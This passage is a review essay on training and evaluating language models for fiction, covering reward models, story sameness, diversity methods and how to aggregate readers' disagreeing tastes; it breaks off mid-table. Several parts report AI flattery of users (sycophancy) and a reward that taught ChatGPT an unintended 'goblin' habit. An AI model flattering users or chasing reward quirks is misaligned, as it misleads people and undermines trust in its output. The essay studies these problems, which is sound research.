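Ling and colleagues tried to improve stories without training on judgements of them. They started with 400 questions, half about politics and half about research on language processing, in which users describe themselves and their views before asking for the model's opinion. They recorded each model's answers after telling it to be a sycophant, and again after telling it not to be. They then trained the model to make the sycophantic answers less likely when nobody had asked for flattery, and rewarded the other answers.

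Flattering answers often begin with a phrase such as "You are absolutely right!", and a model could learn to drop the phrase while still agreeing with everything. To prevent this, the researchers gave the first 15 tokens of each answer no more than a tenth of the normal weight in training. The training reduced how often both models chose the user's preferred answer on test questions. Llama's rate fell from about 90% to 49%, close to the rate for random answers, and Qwen's fell from 91% to 77%.

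The retrained models' stories beat the originals' in most comparisons, but language models made every judgement. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that Ling and colleagues had trained on LitBench's Reddit votes chose the winners, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the stories for Creative Writing v3. On that benchmark, Qwen's score rose from 31.1 to 34.2, and Llama's change was similarly small. Neither Qwen nor Llama was trained on either judge's scores, so neither could learn to exploit them, but the judges' ordinary biases could still have affected the results.

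Ling and colleagues also tested whether any similar retraining would have the same effect. When they used a safety-related target instead of sycophancy, the retrained Llama's stories beat the original model's 57% of the time, but the retrained Qwen's won only 29% of the time. Two other variants failed to match the sycophancy results on either model. These results suggest that the choice of target matters.

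It is less clear that flattery itself makes stories worse. Across 30 versions of Llama saved during training, sycophancy and LitBench win rates had a correlation of −0.96. But any two measures that change steadily during training will be strongly correlated, even if neither affects the other. Ling and colleagues say they have not established a causal relationship.

### What AI companies report

Companies have published little about how they train their leading models to write fiction. Anthropic's summary of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, lists creative tasks among the model's uses. It describes the training that followed pre-training only as substantial and intended to make the model an effective assistant with the values in Claude's constitution, which sets out how the model should behave.

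In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a model that he called "really good" at creative writing and posted its short story about AI and grief, which divided readers, according to The Week's *OpenAI's new model is 'really good' at creative writing*. When a user complained in January 2026 that GPT-5.2's writing was unwieldy, Altman replied that OpenAI had "screwed that up", according to Futurism's *Regression to Mean*. The company had put coding and reasoning first, Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* reports. This suggests that a model's prose can get worse as its other abilities improve, but Altman's remarks don't reveal what in the training caused the decline.

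OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a more detailed account, but it concerns style in general. After the company launched GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, mostly in metaphors. The cause was a reward meant to encourage a playful style in ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other responses to the same task.

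The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often in Nerdy responses as in others. As the word became more common in Nerdy responses during training, it also increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without that personality, even though the reward did not apply to them.

Such a habit can develop partly because the training algorithm makes every word of a high-scoring response more likely, including words that add nothing to its quality. OpenAI also found goblins in the examples it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. Some of those examples came from earlier models, so the habit could pass from one model to the next even after OpenAI removed the reward.

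OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company also added an instruction to its coding tool not to mention goblins. OpenAI had investigated because users and employees complained, and no standard test had detected the problem. A habit like this can be charming in a single response, so a judge who reads responses one at a time may never object to it.

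### Who judged the final stories

The three experiments differ in what guided the training and in who checked the results:

| Study | What guided training | Judge of the final stories |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and Benton | Scores from Claude Opus 4.1, or from a Qwen judge updated to match it | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| *Rewarding Creativity* | A reward model trained on choices by screenwriters and language models | People |
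| Ling and colleagues | Flattering and non-flattering answers to survey questions | A reward model trained on Reddit votes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Human readers thus confirmed only the gains in *Rewarding Creativity*. Readers preferred GPT-4o's imitations of well-known authors more often after researchers had fine-tuned it on those authors' books, but that training used the books, not judgements of quality. When Xia and colleagues used StoryReward to pick the best of several stories, people mostly approved of its choices, but this did not change the model that wrote the stories.

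A similar check of Ye and Benton's results would take only about 20 hours of reading at an ordinary pace. They set aside 150 prompts for evaluation, so a reader would compare 150 pairs of 1,000-word stories, with one story in each pair from the original model and one from the trained model. This would show whether people also notice the 39-point difference.

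## Why machine stories resemble one another

Ye and Benton chose by hand when to stop training because their model's stories were becoming alike. Models already in wide use have the same problem. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) sent 5,000 requests such as "Write a story", with no further instructions, to each of four models: GPT-5.4-Mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a small OLMo model from the Allen Institute for AI.

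Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of them and the name Elias in 26.5%. Two of the other words are names, Mara (16.7%) and Elara (13.1%), and the rest are occupations, such as keeper, clockmaker and librarian. More than half of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

Hamilton and Mimno picked the 11 words because they were the most common names, places and occupations in these stories, so some concentration was guaranteed. The requests were also as vague as possible, and people who ask for something specific probably get more variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites a companion study in which every story had to include five given things. Without that requirement, the rate of near-duplicate stories rose from 38% to 71%.

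### The search for Elias

The simplest explanation would be that models copy what is common in their training data. Hamilton and Mimno tested this by counting the 11 words in 2,700 contemporary novels and in OLMo 3's public training data. The table shows how often three of them occur per million words. "Post-training" covers everything after pre-training, including supervised fine-tuning and training on preferences.

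| Word | Machine stories | Published novels | Fiction in pre-training data | Fiction in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| Lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The name Elias is about 900 times as common in the machine stories as in the novels. The post-training stories come closest to matching the machine stories, but only 3,053 of those 78,958 post-training stories contain any of the 11 words. A model that used the words as often as its post-training examples do would include at least one in about 4% of its stories.

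The words are more common in the later stages of post-training, appearing in 3.0% of the stories for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% for direct preference optimization and 10.9% for reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that a few examples can have a disproportionate influence when a powerful training method uses them.

Hamilton and Mimno's counts show that frequency alone can't explain the lighthouses, but they don't show that the 3,053 stories caused them, although Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe the result as tracing the pattern to its source. For pairs of preferred and rejected texts, Hamilton and Mimno counted words only in the preferred text. Direct preference optimization uses the difference between the two, so if Elias is equally common in the rejected stories, the pairs don't train the model to favor that name.

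Hamilton and Mimno also suggest a possible reason why these stories are so common. Many of the post-training stories are fan fiction about copyrighted characters or contain adult content. If training teaches a model to avoid both, a story about a lonely lighthouse keeper may be among the safest left. They leave this idea to future work. One test would be to generate stories from OLMo after each training stage and see when lighthouse stories become common.

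Models may also pick up habits from each other. Most of OLMo's post-training stories derive from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to mention goblins could pass from one model to the next through training examples, and the same could happen between companies. That would help explain why lighthouses recur in stories by four developers' models, but not how the habit began.

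### How a preference for the familiar narrows a model

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general cause. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things that are familiar and easy to process. If the people who compare texts for training share this tendency, their choices will have a typicality bias, and the reward model will learn it along with their other preferences.

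Zhang and colleagues write the learned reward as the sum of a text's true quality and a bonus for being likely:

$$r(x,y)=q(x,y)+\alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here q is the true quality, π_ref is the starting model, and α is the strength of the bias. The exact solution for RLHF multiplies the starting model's probability for each text by exp(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for divergence. Since exp((α/β) ln π_ref) is the same as π_ref raised to the power α/β, putting the biased reward into that solution gives

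$$\pi_\star(y\mid x)\;\propto\;e^{q(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}$$

Suppose a story has three possible endings of equal quality, and the starting model writes them with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The factor for quality is the same for all three, so it cancels out. If α equals β, the power is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 after dividing by their sum, 0.46. The rarest ending almost disappears, although readers would have liked it just as much as the others. If β is half as large, the power is 3 and the probability of the most common ending rises to about 0.89.

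More preference data would not solve this, because even a reward model that predicted people's choices perfectly would reproduce their bias. The effect is strongest where many texts are about equally good, as in fiction. In a task with one right answer, the difference in true quality would usually outweigh the bias.

### How strong the bias is

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same request and had equal correctness ratings, then tested whether people rated the more likely answer as more helpful. They measured likelihood with two base models, which gave estimates of 0.57 and 0.65 for α. When the two answers differed in likelihood by one standard deviation, the more likely one had roughly a 59% chance of getting the higher helpfulness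 rating.

Two answers can be equally correct without being equally good. The more likely one may also be clearer or better organized, which would be a sound reason to prefer it. The answers also weren't stories, and readers of fiction may have less patience with familiar writing. Many of the winning Reddit stories in LitBench had a twist. However, readers in Tutone and colleagues' study rated more predictable stories slightly higher.

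The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula, because α there multiplies the log probability of the whole text, while Zhang and colleagues estimated it for the average log probability per token. For an ending of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the total. With β at 0.1, the power is only 1.06, and the probability of the most common of the three endings rises from 0.60 to 0.61.

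The same bias has a much larger effect on style, since a conventional style makes nearly every token a little more likely. In Nik Khah and Bahreini's experiment, paired stories typically differed by 0.4 in average log probability per token. With a gap of that size, the bias adds 0.23 to the more predictable story's reward. At β = 0.1, this raises the odds that the trained model writes that story rather than the other about tenfold. So the bias could plausibly explain why trained models write more predictable prose. It explains the lighthouses less well, unless choosing a lighthouse also makes the rest of the story more predictable.

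Preference training can't be the only cause, because variety also falls before it begins. Zhang and colleagues had Tulu 3, an open model, continue poems after each stage of its training. They measured diversity as one minus the average similarity in meaning between the continuations, expressed as a percentage. Diversity fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, which only trains the model to imitate examples, and then to 10.8% after direct preference optimization.

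Another possible cause is the template that marks where the user's request ends and the model's answer begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that this template alone made story completions more alike, even when they set the model to choose unlikely words more often.

### Why judges of single stories miss the sameness

A reader who sees one story about a character named Elias in a lighthouse has no reason to object to the name or the setting. They become tiresome only after several such stories, and the people who judge texts for training rarely see several. These judges usually compare two stories and pick one. If both are set in a lighthouse, the data records which one they picked but not that the stories were alike.

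A reward model scores each story using only that story and the request, and RLHF maximizes the average score. Suppose one model always writes the same story, which readers rate 7 out of 10, and another writes a hundred different stories that average 6.8. The first model has the higher average and will probably win more pairwise comparisons, even though anyone who wanted a second story would be better off with the other model.

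Doshi and Hauser (2024) studied stories that people wrote with help from AI. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) reports that in their study, this help could raise the ratings of individual stories but also made the stories more similar to each other. Each writer had a good reason to accept the help, but none of them could see how it affected the whole collection.

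Researchers can detect sameness by asking a model to do the same task many times. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) tested 18 models this way on 112 everyday writing tasks, such as emails, essays and social media posts. Each model attempted each task up to ten times, and the researchers counted how many attempts began with the same five words. On a scale from 0 (no repetition) to 100 (always the same opening), DeepSeek V4 Pro scored lowest at 24.8, which means that about three in ten attempts, on average, shared the most common opening. Mistral Large scored highest at 91.2, or about nine in ten.

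Some of this repetition is harmless, since emails to the same person often begin with the same greeting. But removing greetings and headings lowered the scores by no more than 8.7 points. In all 72 comparisons, the models' vocabulary was more varied than that of human texts of the same type. A model can therefore use a wide range of words within each text and still start nearly every text the same way.

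Roongta and colleagues also asked visitors to a website which of two models' texts seemed sloppier. The votes showed no clear relationship with the benchmark's overall scores, which combine repeated openings with length, paragraph rhythm and stock phrases. The researchers consider the votes too noisy to show whether a relationship exists. More votes would not have helped much with repeated openings, because voters saw only one text from each model at a time.

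### When fine-tuning increases variety

Skobelev and colleagues dispute that language models are inherently repetitive. They measure the chance that two of a model's outputs for the same request match, and divide it by the same chance for the people the model should imitate. The model is too uniform if this ratio is above 1 and too varied if it is below 1. For the three endings, the chance of a match is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46 before training and about 0.65 after, so the ratio is about 1.4.

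Researchers fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to social surveys and on human solutions to programming problems. On the surveys, three of the models started out more uniform than people, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On the programming problems, where the researchers measured similarity instead of exact matches, the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than people. Fine-tuning on enough human examples moved both high and low ratios towards 1, the human level, but using too few could leave a model either too uniform or too varied.

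This is good evidence that imitation can preserve variety if the examples are varied and numerous. It applies less to preference training, which optimizes for high scores rather than for matching the range of human outputs. Skobelev and colleagues tested no fiction, and they accept that the narrowing caused by preference training can persist no matter how much preference data developers collect.

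In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on stories from r/WritingPrompts. These models wrote more varied stories than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or DeepSeek-R1, though less varied ones than the Reddit users. Chung and colleagues think the models' stories may be more varied because the training data included a range of responses to each prompt.

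### Asking for several stories at once

The easiest remedy is to change only the request. In verbalized sampling, the user asks for five stories instead of one, each with an estimate of its probability. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model trained to give the most typical response will answer "tell me a joke" with its most typical joke. When the model is asked for a range of jokes with probabilities, the most typical response is a varied set, which may resemble what the model learned in pre-training. The user can also ask only for stories with a stated probability below 10%.

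In one example, the stories had to begin with the words "Without a goodbye". An ordinary request produced three stories that all opened with a woman named Elara who had vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. Verbalized sampling produced one story about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, another about the last star going out, and a third about a DJ who collapses in the middle of a song.

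Readers rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | Ordinary request | Request for a list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The paper's headline improvement of 25.7% in human ratings is the result for poems. For stories, the improvement is about 12%. Asking for a list without probabilities worked almost as well as asking for one with them for jokes, but hardly helped with stories.

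The effect of verbalized sampling on quality depends on the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored poems written with the method about as highly as ordinary ones on average, but the basic version lowered quality, especially in smaller models. More elaborate versions, such as having the model reason before writing, raised quality in larger models. All of these quality scores came from Claude, because the human readers rated only how different the texts were. The method also takes more computing than generating a single story, and quality drops if the user asks for too many stories at once.

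It is unclear how much the probabilities add. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), a comparison on short factual questions, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers when simply asked for 100 of them, and 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. Short questions are a poor guide to fiction, but the result suggests trying a plain request for several stories first.

### Replacing the names

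Each request for a story is separate, so a model that has written about a character called Elias a thousand times has no record of it. To measure how often characters' names repeat across stories, Mozo Quesada and colleagues collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models. The chance that two characters from the same model's stories had the same name was 7.3% on average. In the French stories, 16.6% of the characters were called Leo, compared with 0.7% of French babies.

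Telling the models to avoid clichéd names did not help. Banning each model's 20 most common names lowered the chance of a match to about 1.6%, but nearly all the remaining matches came from other names that the models then repeated. Gemma 3, for example, named 44 characters Hemlock. The models also invented more names, and in English the share of characters with a name from the official register fell from 52% to 20%.

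The researchers' own method has the model write the story with placeholders for names and then suggest five sets of names with probabilities. A program keeps count of earlier names and chooses the most probable set in which every name is still rare. This lowered the chance of a match to 0.4%, and 44% of the English names were still in the register. The method uses 3.3 times as many tokens as an ordinary request. Most of the improvement came from the placeholders and the five suggestions, which reduced matches by 89% without the count.

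Three readers, including one of the researchers, compared a small number of these stories with ordinary ones without knowing which was which. A majority found the new names more natural in six of the eight pairs where they had a preference, but the ordinary story more creative in seven of ten. Both results could be due to chance, so the test doesn't rule out a gain or a loss in quality. Mozo Quesada and colleagues don't claim that the plots became more varied.

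### Rewarding stories that differ

Chung and colleagues modified direct preference optimization, a training method that ordinarily counts every pair of a preferred and a rejected story equally. They multiplied each pair's loss by a weight δ that grows the more the preferred story differs from the other stories for the same prompt. The model therefore learns more from a good, unusual story than from a good, typical one.

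In an invented example, four stories have average distances from the others of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. The method first stretches these to run from 0 to 1, which gives 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. It then scales them to add up to four, the number of stories, so the weights become 0, 0.57, 1.14 and 2.29. The most typical story has a weight of zero, so the model learns nothing from a pair in which that story wins, however good it is.

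This probably explains why quality fell when Chung and colleagues allowed at most four stories per prompt, which left a large share of the pairs with no weight. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1, or choosing better stories as winners, restored most or all of the quality but lost some of the added variety. In the full dataset, at least half of the prompts had only two stories. The method changes nothing for those prompts, because two stories are equally far from each other and so get equal weights.

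According to The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range*, Midjourney's method made texts 23% more diverse and lowered their quality score by 5%. The score came from a reward model trained on Reddit votes. The model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the actual votes, so it could miss a moderate loss of quality.

Chung and colleagues also compared sets of four stories, a design that lets judges see repetition:

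| Share of comparisons | New method | GPT-4o | | New method | Ordinary preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More diverse set | 100% | 0% | | 62% | 26% |
| Set with the best story | 68% | 24% | | 50% | 34% |

All the differences were statistically significant except 50% against 34%. However, the judges were five of the researchers. They didn't know which model had written which set, but they read summaries, so they couldn't assess the prose. Asking which set contains the best story also favors varied sets, because four different attempts are more likely to include an outstanding one than four similar attempts of the same average quality. That is useful to someone who asks for several stories and keeps one, but it doesn't show that a single story from the new model is better.

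*Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the idea by combining the diversity score with scores for novelty, surprise and quality. Developers choose how much each score counts. The surprise score works directly against typicality bias, because it favors text to which a language model assigns a low probability. Nonsense also gets a low probability, so the quality score has to keep the model being trained from producing it.

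A newer method trains the model to mark passages where it should write more freely, like a base model. *CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) reports that annotators found the resulting stories more creative than the ordinary trained model's in 70.3% of cases, with no loss of quality.

Most of these methods aim to increase differences in wording or overall meaning, and researchers usually judge the methods by measuring those same differences. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examines two other features of stories, the type of opening and the emotional arc (how the mood rises and falls). Both became more uniform even in models trained with methods designed to preserve diversity. Two stories can therefore count as diverse because their characters, settings and vocabulary differ, even though both begin the same way and move from loneliness to hope.

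## Whose taste a model should learn when readers disagree

Even if a model can write many kinds of story, its developers have to decide which kinds to reward. A conventional reward model scores all stories on a single scale of quality. This works well when readers have mostly similar tastes and disagree because their judgments are inconsistent, but badly when their tastes consistently differ.

### A separate model for each reader

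In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno try to explain why some studies find that readers prefer machine-written stories and others find the opposite. They suspected that the readers wanted different things, and combined five datasets with 1,471 texts and 101 readers to test this. The readers' preferences varied enormously across four of the datasets:

| Texts | Readers | Machine text preferred |
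|---|---|---|
| 122 film synopses, half from public film databases and half by a small language model | 68 business students | 57.6% |
| 65 comic stories, 5 by people and 60 by 12 language models | 10 creative-writing students | 23.0% |
| 180 film synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron or GPT-4 | 6 critics | 13.1% |
| 48 stories from the 2023 Torrance study | 7 experts | 2.2% |

The fifth dataset has 1,056 short stories, mostly by older models, which crowd-workers rated.

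The researchers measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, reading difficulty, changes of mood and how predictable the wording was to a language model. They trained a classifier for each reader to predict which of two texts that reader had scored higher, using only the differences in these features. They then calculated how much each feature contributed to each classifier's predictions and divided the readers into two groups based on how similar these contributions were.

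Most of the business students and crowd-workers fell into one group, whose choices depended largely on sentence length and complexity, vocabulary and ease of reading. The other group included most of the critics and professional writers, and gave more weight to variety of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical devices and mood. The creative-writing students were split between the two. The groups matched expertise closely, even though the sorting used no information about anyone's training.

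However, the critics and the business students read different texts. A feature can only help predict someone's choices if it varies among the texts they read. Pron's synopses vary in mood far more than GPT-4's do, so a critic who prefers Pron for any reason will seem to care about mood. The difference between the two groups may therefore partly reflect the different texts they read. The blind comparisons of author imitations are better evidence, because trained writers and general readers judged the same excerpts and still disagreed.

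The percentages in the table also depend on the writers. The 23.0% figure combines 12 language models of very uneven quality, and GPT-4's stories scored higher than the human ones on most criteria. The vocabulary measure also seems wrong. It divides one count by another, so it can't be negative, yet its average for the human film synopses is −646.

### Rankings for 115 voters

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) report a more extreme result for people who vote on chatbots' answers. From 13,383 users of Chatbot Arena (later LM Arena), they selected the 115 who had voted at least 25 times. They ranked up to 20 models separately for each voter and compared these rankings with the overall one. With the Bradley–Terry model, the average rank correlation was 0.04, so the overall ranking was almost useless for predicting a typical voter's. With Elo ratings, a chess system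 that adjusts two models' ratings after each vote, the average was 0.43.

Both figures come from the same votes. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that the Bradley–Terry model captures individual taste better and that Elo smooths it away. But Elo starts every model at the same rating, so smoothing can't create agreement with the overall ranking. The 0.43 therefore reflects some agreement in the votes, which the Bradley–Terry rankings apparently lost. Those rankings are unstable when votes are few, since a model that wins its only vote has no finite best-fitting score.

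Noise probably lowers the 0.43 too. The voters averaged 59 queries each, so each of the 20 models appeared in only about six of a typical voter's comparisons. A model whose answers a voter prefers 60% of the time in the long run would win three or fewer of six votes 46% of the time. Two voters with identical tastes could easily get quite different rankings.

To test whether differences in taste explain the result, the researchers could pool all the votes, assign them at random to 115 simulated voters and calculate the same correlations. If the simulated voters also averaged about 0.43, differences in taste would not be needed to explain the result. The paper's confidence intervals don't answer this question, because they only show how precisely the paper estimates the average over the 115 real voters.

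The study also has no separate result for creative writing. Its voters asked about history, science, mathematics and much else. Someone who mostly asks for code may rank the models differently from someone who mostly asks for poems, even if the two would agree about every poem. Gârbacea and colleagues predicted individual Elo ratings from the topics and style of a voter's queries, with 35% less error than the average ratings gave. But they tested this on only 18 voters and chose the predictor's design by its results on the same 18.

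### Predicting one reader's choices

*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on individual taste in creative writing. Sixty people each read 100 pairs of passages and chose the one they preferred in each pair. The passages were about 150 words long and came from novels, poems, Reddit stories and machine-written texts. Three people judged each pair. The average kappa between readers was 0.14, so two readers agreed about 57% of the time if they chose each side equally often.

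One study trained a small language model on 90 of each reader's choices and tested it on the remaining ten. On average, these personal models correctly predicted 75.8% of the remaining choices, while a model trained on the majority's choices predicted the majority's choice 67.7% of the time. This seems to be a strong argument for learning each reader's taste separately.

The researchers tested each model after every one of ten rounds of training and kept the best result. With only ten pairs in a test, luck can raise the best score considerably. A model that guessed at random would average about 74% if its ten attempts were independent. Successive rounds of training are not independent, so the real inflation must be smaller, but it could still account for much of the 75.8%. The majority model had about 200 pairs in each test, so luck affects its best score much less. The eight-point difference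 is therefore poor evidence that individual taste is easier to predict than shared taste.

The personal models became more accurate as they saw more of a reader's choices. Every reader had also answered questions about their reading habits, favorite genres and the qualities they valued, such as rich characters or a surprising plot, but these answers were of little use for predicting which passages they chose. This may be because people describe their tastes badly, or because a 150-word passage is too short for rich characters to matter.

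*Rushes* (Xu, Leandro and colleagues, 2026) had many more people but less information about each. In its six interactive stories, 8,167 Xbox players chose what should happen next, usually from four options. A method that always picked the most popular option predicted 36.4% of the choices. One that also used a player's earlier choices predicted 37.7%, and GPT-5 predicted only 34.2% with the same kind of history. The average player made only 5.4 choices, so the small gain from personal data doesn't show that players have similar tastes. Players were also choosing events, which is different from judging how well they are written.

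Readers disagree a lot, but these studies don't show how much of the disagreement is stable. Researchers could find out by having the same readers judge the same pairs again a few weeks later. If readers agreed with themselves 85% of the time and with each other 57% of the time, most of the disagreement would reflect taste. If they agreed with themselves only 60% of the time, a model personalized to one reader would have little to learn.

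### What one reward model does with disagreement

Suppose that the differences are stable and a developer trains one reward model on everyone's choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model will then rank texts by their Borda count, a voting rule. A text's Borda count is the average share of judges who prefer it to each of the other texts:

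$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b\neq a}P(a\succ b)$$

Here *n* is the number of texts. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of texts is equally likely to be compared, and that the reward model can give each text any score. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, but the result shows where more data would lead.

In a hypothetical example, readers rank a plain story (P), a literary one (L) and a compromise between them (C) from best to worst. Forty percent rank them P, C, L, another 40% rank them L, C, P, and the remaining 20% rank them C, P, L.

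| Story | Preferred to P | Preferred to C | Preferred to L | Borda count | First choice of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | – | 40% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| C | 60% | – | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| L | 40% | 40% | – | 40% | 40% |

The compromise wins, although only a fifth of readers like it best. The Bradley–Terry scores that best fit these percentages are about 0.27 for C, 0 for P and −0.27 for L. The differences are small, but RLHF magnifies them. If the starting model writes all three equally often and β (the penalty for moving away from that model) is 0.1, the ideal trained model writes C 93% of the time, P 6% and L 0.4%, so the two-fifths of readers who like literary stories best will almost never get one.

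Whether this is a bad outcome depends on how much readers like their second choice. Suppose everyone rates their favorite 10 and their least favorite 0. If they rate their second choice 6, C has the highest average rating, at 6.8, against 5.2 for P and 4.0 for L. If they rate it 2, P has the highest average, at 4.4, and C averages 3.6. Readers make the same pairwise choices in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the average ratings from comparisons alone, however many it has.

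A story's Borda count also depends on which other stories the judges read. Suppose 55% of readers rank a mystery first, a romance second and a dull story last, while 45% rank the romance first, the dull story second and the mystery last. The romance has a Borda count of 72.5% and the mystery 55%, so the reward model scores the romance higher, even though most readers prefer the mystery.

The mystery's fans could reverse this by pretending to prefer the dull story to the romance. The romance would fall to 45%, leaving the mystery in first place. Paid judges have little reason to do this, but people who vote on a chatbot they use might.

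Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each text instead of one number. This could distinguish a story that divides readers from one that everybody finds mediocre. When they scored each chatbot answer near the bottom of its range, the reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one 13% of the time, down from 25%. Scoring fiction this way would be a mistake, because it would penalize stories that some readers love and others hate. The range also can't separate disagreement between readers from inconsistent judgments by the same reader unless the data records who made each choice.

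### The average reader

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of this field, separates two decisions a developer must make: whose judgements define success, and what the model should do when those judgements conflict. A developer who trains a model on the average reader makes both decisions at once, by counting everyone's judgements and having the model follow the average when they conflict.

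Averaging many readers' preferences has a democratic appeal, since nobody's education or profession gives their taste extra weight. It is also practical, because it cancels out inconsistent judgments and a developer doesn't need to know anything about the person who asks for a story. In the *LiteraryTaste* data, a general-purpose language model given no examples predicted the majority's choices about as well as the model trained on them.

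But an average can hide a large group that dislikes all the top-ranked options. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues show this in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) with six models, *a* to *f*. In one population, 60% of users rank them in alphabetical order and 40% in reverse. In another, opinions are more mixed, and everyone's favorite is *a*, *b* or *c*. For every pair of models, the share of users who prefer one to the other is the same in both populations, so the Bradley–Terry model produces the same ranking for both. The top three include every user's favorite in the second population, but in the first they are the three models that 40% of users like least.

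Haghtalab and colleagues want a ranking's top *k* places to represent every large group. In their strictest version, at most 1/*k* of users may prefer any one excluded model to all *k* listed models. The top three in the first population fail this test because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer *f* to all three. Their method for building a fairer ranking needs several comparisons from each user to detect which users agree with each other. The proof for their basic selection method guarantees only that at most about 16/*k* of users prefer the same excluded model to all those listed. For a list of three, that bound is above 100%, but the method did much better in their experiments.

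### The trained critic

Hume's essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757) is the classic argument for giving some judges more weight than others. He retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two of Sancho Panza's relatives taste a barrel of wine. One notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather strap. Hume thinks some readers likewise notice qualities in a book that others miss. He takes the standard of taste to be the joint verdict of good critics, who have practiced, compared many works and freed themselves from prejudice.

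The argument for training on such critics' judgments is that ordinary readers may value the same qualities once they notice them. Someone who reads a story quickly may miss how the opening prepared for the ending, and only realize why the story works on a second reading.

A developer who wants to find good critics of stories can check their verdicts only against other verdicts. Hume relied partly on whether admiration for a work lasted, as it has for Homer across very different ages and countries, but a developer can't wait centuries. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued that taste reflects social background. If so, a panel of creative-writing graduates may partly teach a model the tastes of their profession.

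Hume accepted that critics can't settle every difference in taste. He thought a reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being wrong at any age. So even a developer who accepts his standard of taste could use critics to detect bad writing, such as an ending that contradicts the plot, and let readers choose between a good thriller and a good elegy.

### The individual user

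Most people read alone, so a story written for one reader doesn't have to please anyone else. With information on which of the plain, literary and compromise stories each reader prefers, a model could give everyone their first choice. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats this kind of personalization as a form of steerable pluralism, in which a model adopts a particular perspective when directed to.

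The evidence that a model can learn a reader's taste from a few choices is weak. Another problem is that a personal model learns from what the reader has already read and liked, so someone who has only read thrillers will get more thrillers. A novel that changes a reader's taste is one that their earlier choices didn't predict, so a model that follows those choices closely would rarely write it.

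Readers can avoid part of this problem by describing the story they want. A request for a quiet story without a twist is much more specific than a survey answer saying that the reader likes an original style, and the reader can ask for something different the next day. Requests also let readers choose something unfamiliar on purpose. But requests don't help readers who can't describe what they want, and those readers might benefit most from a personal model.

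### A spread of styles

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) defines two options besides steering. A model has distributional pluralism if the proportions of its answers match those of a chosen population. It has Overton pluralism if it presents the whole range of reasonable answers. Both ideas come from work on questions about which people disagree, but they can be adapted to stories.

Matching the population would protect minority tastes. In the example with three stories, the model would write P 40% of the time, L 40% and C 20%, so literary stories would not vanish as they do under RLHF. This matters especially if machines come to write a large part of what a society reads.

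It works less well for a single reader, because the model doesn't match the stories to the people who want them:

| What the reader gets | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
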